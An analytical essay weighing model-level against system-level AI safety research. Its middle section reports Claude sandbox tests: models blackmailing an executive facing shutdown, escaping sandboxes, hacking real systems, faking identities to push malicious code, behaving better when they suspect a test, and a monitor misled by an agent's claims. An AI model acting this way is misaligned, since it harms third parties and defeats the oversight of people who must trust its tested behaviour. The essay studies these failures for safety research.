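# Tractability and feedback loops as reasons to concentrate AI safety work on individual models

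## The argument for working on individual models, and the streetlight reply

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of its technical work concerns models, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are familiar examples. An agent is a model that a developer has given tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and allowed to work through a long task on its own.

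Model-level work is safety research that tests, explains or changes one model or one agent at a time. A typical project searches for prompts that lead a model to give dangerous instructions, retrains the model to refuse them, and tests it again. System-level work deals with harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, or from AI's combined effect on markets and institutions. Most safety research is model-level. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 72% of peer-reviewed safety papers as work on explaining models' inner workings, attacking models to find faults, or training them to behave as intended.

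An AI office assistant that deletes the wrong folder and then reports success is a model-level problem. Anyone can reproduce the fault with that assistant alone, and its developer can fix it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if every diner has one, nobody can find a table, even though each assistant has done what its user wanted. This is a multi-agent risk, which arises from interaction between AI agents. A systemic risk spreads further, through a market, infrastructure or society. For example, if millions of assistants watch for better interest rates and move their users' savings on the same afternoon, sound banks can run short of cash.

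*Why multi-agent safety is important*, by Akbir Khan and Robert Kirk, compares a newly released AI system to a child starting school. The parents can check each evening that the child still holds the values they taught. The paper likens safety research on single systems to preparing the child for a class of one, when the actual class has thirty pupils, some of them older, cleverer and badly behaved.

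### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. They sort multi-agent failures by what the agents want and by what everyone else wants from them:

- **Miscoordination:** the agents share a goal and still fail to fit their actions together.
- **Conflict:** the agents have different goals that partly overlap, and they end up with an outcome that some of them could have improved on at no cost to the others. The term covers wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake.
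- **Collusion:** the agents cooperate where others need them to compete, as when sellers' pricing programs keep petrol expensive.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals, so more capable agents may produce worse results. Making each agent loyal to its own user does not help much either, because two loyal agents will still clash if their users' interests conflict.

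They also ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull to the left. Another model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose an action. Copies without this training failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised copies failed in 31 of 40. Each specialised copy would have passed a test on its own country's rules, so testing either alone would have missed the fault. The researchers built the clash into the training, so the failure rate doesn't show how often such clashes occur on real roads. The experiment does show that a multi-agent failure can be produced and counted on a small budget.

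### The defence in five premises

People who defend the field's concentration on single models seldom write the whole argument down. Assembled from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Researchers can run controlled experiments on a single model.
2. They can measure whether a change made the model safer.
3. The developer can apply the result, by retraining the model, delaying its release or withdrawing it.
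4. System-level work lacks all three: it offers little to experiment on, no agreed measure of progress, and nobody in a position to act on the findings.
5. So additional safety effort should go to individual models.

Experiments and measurement together form a feedback loop, in which researchers try something, measure the result and correct course. A deployment lever is a decision through which a finding changes what a company releases, as in the third premise. An empirical handle is an experiment, dataset or indicator that lets researchers study a risk. The fourth premise is, in effect, that system-level risks have neither empirical handles nor deployment levers.

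Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the best-known statement of the case for feedback. The company, which develops Claude, wrote that "Constantly iterating against a source of 'ground truth' is usually crucial for scientific progress". It reasoned that there are too many possible AI systems and possible failures to explore by thought alone. Researchers who only theorise may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. For AI safety, the ground truth would come mainly from training and testing models.

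Two years earlier, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had made a more specific proposal in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). She wanted researchers to take existing models that knew more than many people about some subject, such as medicine, and work out how to get that knowledge out of them reliably. One method she suggested, "sandwiching", illustrates the kind of feedback loop available in this field. For example, researchers first train a model to translate between English and French with help from people fluent in both languages, then try to reach the same quality using only people who know one of the two. The gap between the two versions measures how well the method lets people supervise a model that knows more than they do, and the researchers can try to narrow it week by week. Cotra expected such projects to offer "tractable day-to-day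 work with reasonably good feedback loops", and thought that funders and peers would find it easier to tell whether a paper was progress.

Recent statements of the argument put more weight on what developers can change and on results. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. They favour safety measures that a developer can quickly add to its existing training methods, because powerful systems might arrive by 2030. They define "structural risks" as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person or system alone would not have prevented. They describe these as a much bigger category than the others but leave them out of the plan. Each structural risk tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which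 makes these risks "much harder for an AI developer to address".

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike writes that alignment, the problem of getting models to do what their developers intend, "increasingly looks solvable". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that newer models are both more capable and better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though alignment has not improved as fast as the stakes have risen. Even *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), which calls for a shift towards interaction, grants that single-model techniques have measurably improved reliability and civility. It objects that these techniques govern how one model responds to one input, but not how several models behave together.

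None of these authors defends all five steps. Anthropic was arguing for experiments over pure theory, and in the same document it names disruption of employment, economies and the balance of power as one of two main sources of danger, and lists research on societal impacts among its projects. Cotra compared her proposal with conceptual research, toy problems in simple games, and mainstream work on making models robust and interpretable, but not with system-level work. Shah and colleagues come closest, but their conclusion is about what one developer can do. They add that better methods for shaping models would help governments too, because regulators could then hold models even to loosely worded requirements. A reader who takes any of the three as an argument against studying interaction is supplying the fourth or fifth step themselves.

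The last step of the argument is also incomplete. Even if model-level work has better feedback and better levers, that justifies concentrating effort there only if those advantages outweigh any difference in how much harm is at stake and how many people are already working on it. One way to fill the gap is a division of labour. A commenter on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a post that separates the various reasons for worrying about many AI systems at once, accepts that such reasons matter for AI governance but denies that they should change technical alignment research. This position is coherent, but it concerns who should do the system-level work and gives no reason to fund less of it.

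The fourth premise has respectable support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that researchers find it hard to study or forecast AI's effects on labour, education or political radicalisation. It also says that the risks from agents interacting, on sites such as the AI-built social network Moltbook, are poorly understood. But saying that a risk is hard to study is a weaker claim than saying that it lacks all three, and the driving experiment already provides an experiment and a measure for one multi-agent risk.

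### The streetlight reply

The standard reply takes its name from an old joke. A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a while the man admits that he lost them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look rather than where the thing is likely to be.

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, accuses most of the field of the streetlight effect and offers an explanation. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months' funding. Alice works on a hard problem, how to get a model to reveal what it knows even when its overseers cannot check the answer. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses an easier topic and produces small but tangible results.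 He feels that he is making progress, his funders see output, and he stays. This can happen without anyone misjudging which problems are important. Over a few hundred careers, the field fills up with tractable projects, whatever their value.

Wentworth presents this as a model of the field, offers no data, and says he takes the prevalence of streetlighting as given. He also grants that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. Unlike advocates of system-level work, he wants more people on what he regards as the hard core of aligning a single very capable system, and would recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc for that work. Those advocates can apply his explanation of streetlighting to the neglect of interaction between systems, but not his judgement about which problems matter.

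People who give the streetlight reply can mean that tractability is no evidence of importance, that the measurements available for individual models lack validity, or that someone could make other problems tractable too. A defender of model-level work may have a good answer to only one of these objections.

### Tractability is no evidence of importance

Importance is how much harm solving a problem would prevent. Tractability is how much progress additional money or effort would produce. We can learn almost nothing about how much damage a problem could do from how easy it is to study, but a researcher can go from "we can make progress on this" to "this is where the danger is" without noticing. This happens outside AI too, since studies of human gene research have found that ease of study influences what scientists work on.

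One small exception is that if researchers have looked for a harm with good instruments and found nothing, the harm is probably smaller than they feared. Without good instruments, a lack of findings means little. A sceptic can also directly dispute the importance of system-level risk. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* does this, finding little compelling explanation of how interactions among many well-aligned AIs would end in catastrophe. That objection would apply even if the experiments were easy, so it doesn't depend on the argument from tractability.

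None of this makes tractability irrelevant to where money should go. Effective altruists, who try to direct charitable resources to where they do most good, often compare problems with a rule of thumb that gives it a definite place:

value of additional money ≈ importance × tractability ÷ resources already spent

The division accounts for neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem already receives. It makes sense only if tractability means the progress from a given *percentage* increase in spending, since otherwise the size of the existing budget would count twice. The numbers below are invented. Area A is easier to work on and well funded, area B is harder and has almost no funding, and both are equally important.

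| Area | Importance | Tractability | Already spent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | $200 million | 0.25 |
| B | 100 | 0.2 | $10 million | 2.0 |

The next million dollars does eight times as much good in B, although B is less than half as tractable, because a million dollars enlarges B's budget by 10% and A's by only 0.5%. B's budget is one-twentieth of A's, so B falls behind only if its tractability is below 0.025, one-twentieth of A's. To justify leaving B alone, someone would have to show that it is at least twenty times harder than A, not just harder.

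The same numbers still support funding A. If a funder moves $50 million from A to B, the budgets become $150 million and $60 million, both scores come to 0.33, and there is no reason to move any more. A's advantage in tractability justifies giving it two and a half times as much money as B, but not twenty times as much.

Real estimates would have to replace every figure in the table, and they are hard to get. For neglectedness, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, makes an informed guess that no more than fifty people in the world study emergent multi-agent failures full-time. It suggests that the number stays low because everyone benefits from understanding collective risks, so no single firm has enough reason to pay for the research. Importance is even more contested. If B mattered only an eighth as much as A, the two areas would tie at the starting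 budgets.

The formula can also mislead, because it assumes that the first dollars in a field do the most good and that each later dollar does less. Cotra thought that for most people the value of joining a field rises at first and falls only later, because an empty field has no mentors, nobody to hire and no audience for results. If so, the formula overrates B at $10 million, and a small grant might achieve nothing where a large one would. B's tractability might also be below 0.025. Someone who believes we can't learn anything from experiments on system-level risk should set it at zero, and the formula would then give B a value of zero however neglected it is.

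### The measurements may lack validity

Validity is how well a measurement tracks the harm it stands for. According to this form of the reply, model-level work does have fast feedback, but that feedback may not be about the right thing.

Feedback may be unreliable even for single models. The talk abstract *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments* points out that standard assessments use questionnaire-style prompts to ask a language model what it values or what it would do in an imagined situation. An agent built on the same model can act in such situations, and it handles them quite differently. A commenter on Cotra's post predicted that the most likely way for her programme to go wrong was "you get what you can measure", with models learning to look good to human judges without being good. Wentworth goes further, arguing that a system that can tamper with the sensors used to check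 it may make its own failures undetectable, which would break the loop of trial and correction where people need it most.

Tests of individual agents can also miss failures that arise when agents interact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) holds that safety evaluations of one agent cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. "Cannot" may be too strong as a general rule, since a model that readily deceives people when tested alone presumably behaves worse in a group too. But it is accurate for the two drivers with incompatible rules, because testing either driver alone would not reveal the conflict.

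How much does poor validity cost, if the loop is fast enough? A short calculation gives a feel for it. Suppose researchers have a number of ideas for reducing a harm. Each idea has a true effect, which they cannot see, and a score on some test, which they can. Suppose too that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with a correlation of *r* between them. The researchers adopt the idea with the best score. On average its true effect will then exceed that of a typical idea by

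gain = *r* × (expected best score among *n* ideas)

with everything in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The expected best score rises slowly with the number of ideas: it is 1.16 for five and 2.25 for fifty.

With a fast loop, researchers might test 50 ideas using a measure that correlates only 0.2 with the real target. The gain is 0.2 × 2.25 = 0.45 standard deviations. With a slow loop, they might test 5 ideas in the same time using a measure that correlates 0.8. The gain is 0.8 × 1.16 = 0.93, about twice as much. The fast loop gives the larger gain only if its measure's correlation with the target is above about 0.41 (0.93 / 2.25).

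Extra speed would help the fast loop only a little. Testing 100 ideas instead of 50 would raise its gain from 0.45 to 0.50, whereas doubling the correlation would double the gain. At a correlation of 0.2, the fast loop would have to test more than 300,000 ideas to catch up through speed alone.

These figures are invented, like the budgets of A and B, and the calculation leaves out things that help the defence. The most serious omission is repetition, since the calculation allows only one round of selection, whereas a feedback loop lets each round build on the last. If the fast loop ran ten rounds of five ideas, and the gains simply added up, even a correlation of 0.2 would yield 2.3 standard deviations and easily beat the slow loop's single round. The slow loop's correlation of 0.8 is also generous, because system-level work currently often has few ideas to test and poor measures for testing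 them. If everything else stays the same, the slow loop loses its lead once its correlation falls below 0.39.

Other omissions make the fast loop look better than it is. Researchers who select hard on a measure tend to collect ideas that exploit its flaws, and ten rounds of that can drive its correlation with the target towards zero or below. The calculation also assumes that both loops have the same target. A test of one model may predict the harm that model does alone very well, but hardly predict what happens when thousands of agents interact. A fast loop built on that test would be close to useless for work on those interactions. So besides showing that its loops are fast, the defence needs some evidence of how well model-level tests predict the harms that people most want to prevent.

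### Tractability can be built

The remaining form of the reply treats the difficulty of studying problems beyond individual models as temporary, because tractability depends partly on tools and people can make new ones.

Model-level safety work became tractable partly because people invested in making it so. Cotra remarked in 2021 that her kind of research had only just become possible, since before about 2019 researchers had hardly any models that could outdo people at loosely defined tasks such as giving advice. Anthropic gave the need for access to the largest models as a major reason for the company's existence. It said that many serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that progress on them would be difficult or impossible without such systems. Its founders responded to an intractable research problem by building an institution to make it tractable,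 so it is a little odd to cite that tractability as a reason against similar investment elsewhere.

The alignment researcher Martín Soto applies the same thinking to interaction between agents, though he concedes that multi-agent systems are chaotic and noisy and that shaping the properties of individual agents is the natural place to start. He expects many interventions on groups to need some single-agent alignment technology first. He also lists conditions under which work on interaction would matter: no single AI system gets so far ahead that it decides everything alone, individual agents are aligned well enough, and intelligent agents do not solve their coordination problems unaided. On the last condition, he thinks it 65% likely that there are reasons to expect capable and well-aligned AIs to leave catastrophic conflict unsolved.

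Soto still argues for more work on interaction. Society will introduce agents with certain properties into certain positions, and those agents will then interact with each other and with everything else. Alignment research has mostly been about the first step. Because so few people study the interactions that follow, he thinks additional work on them may achieve a lot, and he considers it the most valuable marginal work that he knows of.

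He proposes a testbed, a controlled environment in which researchers run AI agents and observe them, on the largest scale they can manage. They could let agents make binding commitments or inspect one another, and see whether the group ends up better or worse off. They could change one trait in every agent, then in only a minority, and compare the results. They could look for the best balance between helpfulness and caution in a model when an unknown share of its users intend harm. Militaries have used war games in a similar way for more than a century, and epidemiologists simulate populations of individuals for similar reasons. AI research has an advantage over both because its experiments can use the same agents that researchers are worried about.

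The obstacles Soto names are mostly problems of validity, the same weakness critics find in model-level tests. Computing costs limit researchers to a sparse sample of starting conditions. Making experiments realistic can make them less safe, because the surest way to do it is to connect the agents to the real internet. Somebody has to interpret enormous volumes of interaction, probably with the help of more AI. Above all, the results of short laboratory experiments may not carry over to real events, which are longer and more complicated, and Soto expects some assumptions about this to remain untestable. He allows that a deeper obstacle may make the whole idea unworkable, and sees no way to find out without running the experiments.

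## Sandbox tests of Claude models: a fast loop and its limits

A sandbox is a computing environment that cuts a program off from everything outside it. Anthropic runs its Claude models in sandboxes partly to see whether they stay inside. These tests are one of the best examples a defender of model-level work could choose, because the company can give successive models the same scenarios, count how often each one breaks out, change the training and repeat the test. Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model in June 2026, broke out in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, its November successor, broke out in 3.1%.

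### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published an earlier and more famous set of tests, on blackmail and other forms of "agentic misalignment", its name for an AI agent turning against the organisation that uses it. According to the company's summary in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in imaginary companies, gave each a harmless business goal, and let it read sensitive information and send emails by itself. They then tested the models under two pressures: the company was about to replace the model with a newer version, or it had changed direction in a way that clashed with the model's goal. When a scenario combined both pressures, VentureBeat reported, leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs.

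These rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the scenario. In the best-known version, the emails revealed that the man who planned to shut the model down was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, describes how the team kept closing off the model's other options. When a model tried emailing the chief executive instead, for example, they added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. The 96% rate was measured after the team had removed most of the alternatives, so it doesn't estimate how often office assistants blackmail people. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic stressed that it had set up the tests to force a choice and that the models would normally refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced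 models, complained that summer that many experiments of this type relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.

A contrived scenario can still serve as a repeatable test, and Anthropic reused the blackmail emails to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. By many measures this was the company's best-behaved model so far. It was also much better at recognizing tests, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes. In about 13% of conversations with an automated tester, the model remarked that it was being tested or declined to continue. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test.

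Anthropic then looked inside the model and found patterns of internal activity linked to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". These patterns had grown stronger during training and became active when the model read the blackmail emails. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests far less often and sometimes misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the improvement. It suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, but it could not rule out that awareness was partly responsible for the model's low rates of deception.

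### From 39% to 3.1%

The sandbox tests of 2026 are larger. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the November version, which had more than 1,800 scenarios. In each one, the model received a task inside a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks couldn't be solved inside the sandbox, so a well-behaved model would have to leave them unfinished. The model failed a scenario if it used credentials (such as passwords or access keys) or files that the testers had placed outside the sandbox.

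Two months earlier, Anthropic had published results from a different sandbox test. An AI model acting as an automated auditor made up situations involving software engineering, data work and running computer systems, and the researchers counted concrete attempts to cross the sandbox's boundary. The table compares the two tests. Mythos is the most capable line of Claude models, and Opus and Sonnet are less capable.

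| Model | September test: tried to escape | November test: used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | |
| Opus 5 | 15% | |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. If each model attempted 1,800 scenarios once, Mythos 5 failed about 700 of them and Mythos 5.2 about 56. But the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is only about four scenarios, so a second run could easily reverse it.

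Mythos 5.1 had a perfect score in September but failed one scenario in five in November. The two tests differ in what they count and in how easy it is to get out of the sandbox, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do show how much a failure rate depends on who writes the scenarios. Other evidence also suggested that the September score didn't mean the problem was solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the document that reports the model's pre-release tests, mentions that an outside partner had watched the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

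In its September assessment, Anthropic warned against using these tests for fine-grained rankings of models, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor. It described Mythos 5 as the worst performer throughout, although Sonnet 4.6 had a higher figure for escape attempts in Anthropic's own data. Mythos 5.1 broke out much less often than Mythos 5 in both tests, but the tests don't reliably measure how often either model breaks out.

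### What set the loop going

Anthropic's routine testing did not find the problem with Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rated its conduct in pre-release tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In July, the company discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic eventually identified four such incidents. In the worst, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

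Throughout that incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning (the text a model writes to itself while working) that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic took these statements more or less at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it instead blamed what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively in favour of carrying on. In one experiment behind this conclusion, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual computer outputs from the incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise the outputs as coming from a real system.

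Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution, so it built one and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 39% for Opus 4.8 (which had looked comparable in June), 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5.

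These results came about six weeks after Anthropic first publicly described the incidents, on 30 July. Anthropic now runs the exercise as a standard part of its pre-release testing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi lists a further addition in November, a test of whether a model will publish harmful material to public software libraries. It's difficult to imagine research on markets or institutions moving this fast. But the loop began with an accident on the real internet, and the model had passed the existing tests, which were just as fast.

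Anthropic is less sure what made the newer models better. It mainly suspects that they improved because it had been removing training tasks that allowed reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. Some experimental evidence supports this. In a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, no released Claude model attacked, while a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic also found that adding training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning. It has not confirmed a root cause, and its account only covers models up to Mythos 5.1, so it doesn't explain the later drop from 21% to 3.1%.

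On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, biased reasoning averaged about 4 for Mythos 5 and about 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it analysed the incidents, and it treats the improvement as a side effect of other changes to training. That is good news about the models, but it isn't an example of researchers measuring a fault and then correcting it. The defence's second premise, that developers can measure whether a change made a model safer, requires a known change as well as a measurement. Anthropic measured this improvement, but several changes could have caused it.

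### AISI's test of Mythos 5 and the replays

AISI had its own incident that July. According to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), AISI ran cybersecurity challenges from 25 to 28 July in which agents had to obtain protected information from a simulated network. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers gave the agents internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and did not tell the agents to stay off the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer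 to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

At first AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, so it returned to the question with a replay experiment, published in October. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the method. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its work up to the attack, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

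That edit did not lower the attack rate. When asked, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful, then attacked anyway when the researchers let it continue. It also wrongly described real targets as simulated, but never the reverse. One would expect this pattern if the model's conclusion about its surroundings followed from what it was going to do. In that case, better information about the target would not have prevented the attack.

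Anthropic ran its own replays of the same incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs from one particular point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 and wrote more often that they were being tested.

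AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and restarted most of its testing around the beginning of October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in the meantime AISI tightened the agents' internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI had originally opened up internet access to give agents the tools a real attacker would have. The safer tests are therefore less realistic, and perhaps easier for a model to recognise. Martín Soto named this trade-off between realism and safety as an obstacle to experiments on large groups of agents, and it evidently applies to experiments on single agents too.

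### Why a falling failure rate has two readings

If newer models attack less and also notice tests more, either of two changes could explain their falling attack rate. Training may have improved their behaviour everywhere, or it may have made them better at recognising tests, where they behave well, while changing their behaviour elsewhere less.

Evaluation awareness has risen a lot since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is not comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which counts only cases where the model openly objected or declined to continue. Considering the possibility also doesn't mean that the model believed it was being evaluated. A sensible agent given an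 impossible task and an easy way around the restrictions might well wonder whether the situation was staged, particularly if it was.

A little arithmetic shows why such a high figure matters. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *a* of scenarios. Then

observed failure rate = *a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

Anthropic's users mostly care about the last rate, because they are not testing anything. Suppose the observed failure rate is 3.1% and *a* is 0.96. If suspicion makes no difference, the model also fails 3.1% of the time when it suspects nothing. If suspicion prevents every failure, all the failures fall in the remaining 4% of scenarios, where the rate is 3.1 / 4, or about 78%. The test results are compatible with any rate up to that ceiling. If the model suspected a test only half the time, the ceiling would be 6.2%. The 3.1% and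 the 96% come from different tests by different organisations, so 78% is an illustration, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. But the same low failure rate is much weaker evidence when the model nearly always suspects a test.

Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. To compensate, it uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and research into the models' inner workings.

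Sandbox tests could also overstate the danger, because a model that would never attack a real company might attack an obviously fake one. In every harmful run by Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated cyber exercise, the model believed that at least part of the situation was fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. Anthropic points out that they were right and gives this as one reason to read the results with caution.

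So suspicion can push a score in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks that someone is judging its conduct, and worse if it thinks that nothing around it is real. "Evaluation awareness" covers both, so a single percentage for it cannot show which effect is stronger. Researchers also can't just compare the runs in which a model voices suspicion with those in which it doesn't, because its statements are unreliable. Mythos 5, for example, was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Measures of awareness can also disagree. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that one measure showed more awareness in Opus 4.8 than in other recent models, while Anthropic's automated auditor showed less. Anthropic was confident that the auditor was wrong.

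### Checks that could separate the readings

One check is to suppress the model's internal signs of suspicion and see whether bad behaviour returns, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. This check does not depend on what the model says about itself. Some misbehaviour came back in Sonnet 4.5, but the model still did no worse than its predecessors. The check is limited because researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found.

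Another check uses transcripts of real incidents, which contain genuine evidence that the situation is real. Anthropic rewound each of the July transcripts to just before the harm and let several models choose the next step. In the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 itself held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. In an incident involving Opus 4.7, that model held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. This is some of the best evidence that Mythos 5.1 had really improved. But Opus 5 held back every time in one transcript and almost never in another, so a good result on one transcript is weak evidence about a model. Anthropic adds that each model chose only a single step, continuing from actions a different model had taken.

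Researchers can also change one fact at a time in a transcript to see which ones affect the model's behavior. In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. In replays of the original transcript, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the site that access was forbidden cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved reading without altering anything. A direct instruction that access was prohibited cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real and had wrongly assumed it had permission. In Anthropic's replays of the other incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 stood down only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. These two faults probably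 need different remedies, and a developer could not have told them apart from a failure rate alone.

Testers could also try to remove the cues. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's methods for alignment tests, which include checking whether a model can tell a test from real use. If a model can't tell them apart even when asked to, its good behaviour in the test is much better evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Removing the cues becomes harder as models improve. For instance, Anthropic's automated auditor writes the supposedly human messages in its scenarios, and a capable model may notice that an AI wrote them.

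The most direct check is to watch models in real use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety controls, or launching other agents with permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. But most ordinary work never gives a model both an impossible task and a way around it, so the low rate may only mean that these conditions are rare. Anthropic admits that it does not know how often they arise.

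Monitoring also finds only what the monitors recognise. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors, also an AI model, over the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor too. With those statements removed, it flagged about 50%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

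On this evidence, the first explanation is at least partly right, because some of the improvement carries over to real situations. Nobody has shown how much, and this is least certain for Mythos 5.2, which has the best score and most often suspects it is being tested. The earlier comparison of fast and slow loops depended on the correlation between the test and the harm, which is unknown here. Anthropic's risk ratings reflect this uncertainty. Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both sandbox tests, but with that model the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain. In November the sandbox failure rate was down to 3.1%, and the rating was still "low".

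## The EU AI Act: systemic risk regulated one model at a time

Anthropic could act on its sandbox results because it makes the models it tested. One argument for model-level work is that nobody is in a similar position to act on findings about many interacting systems. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is a useful test of that claim because it aims to control systemic risk but places duties on the developers of individual models.

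### A narrower meaning of systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than people usually do. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models can do many different kinds of task, and high-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread through the chain of companies that build on the models.

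A banking regulator would certainly see a systemic risk in the savings assistants that could drain sound banks. But comparing interest rates and moving money don't require the most advanced models, so the Act's definition probably doesn't cover this risk.

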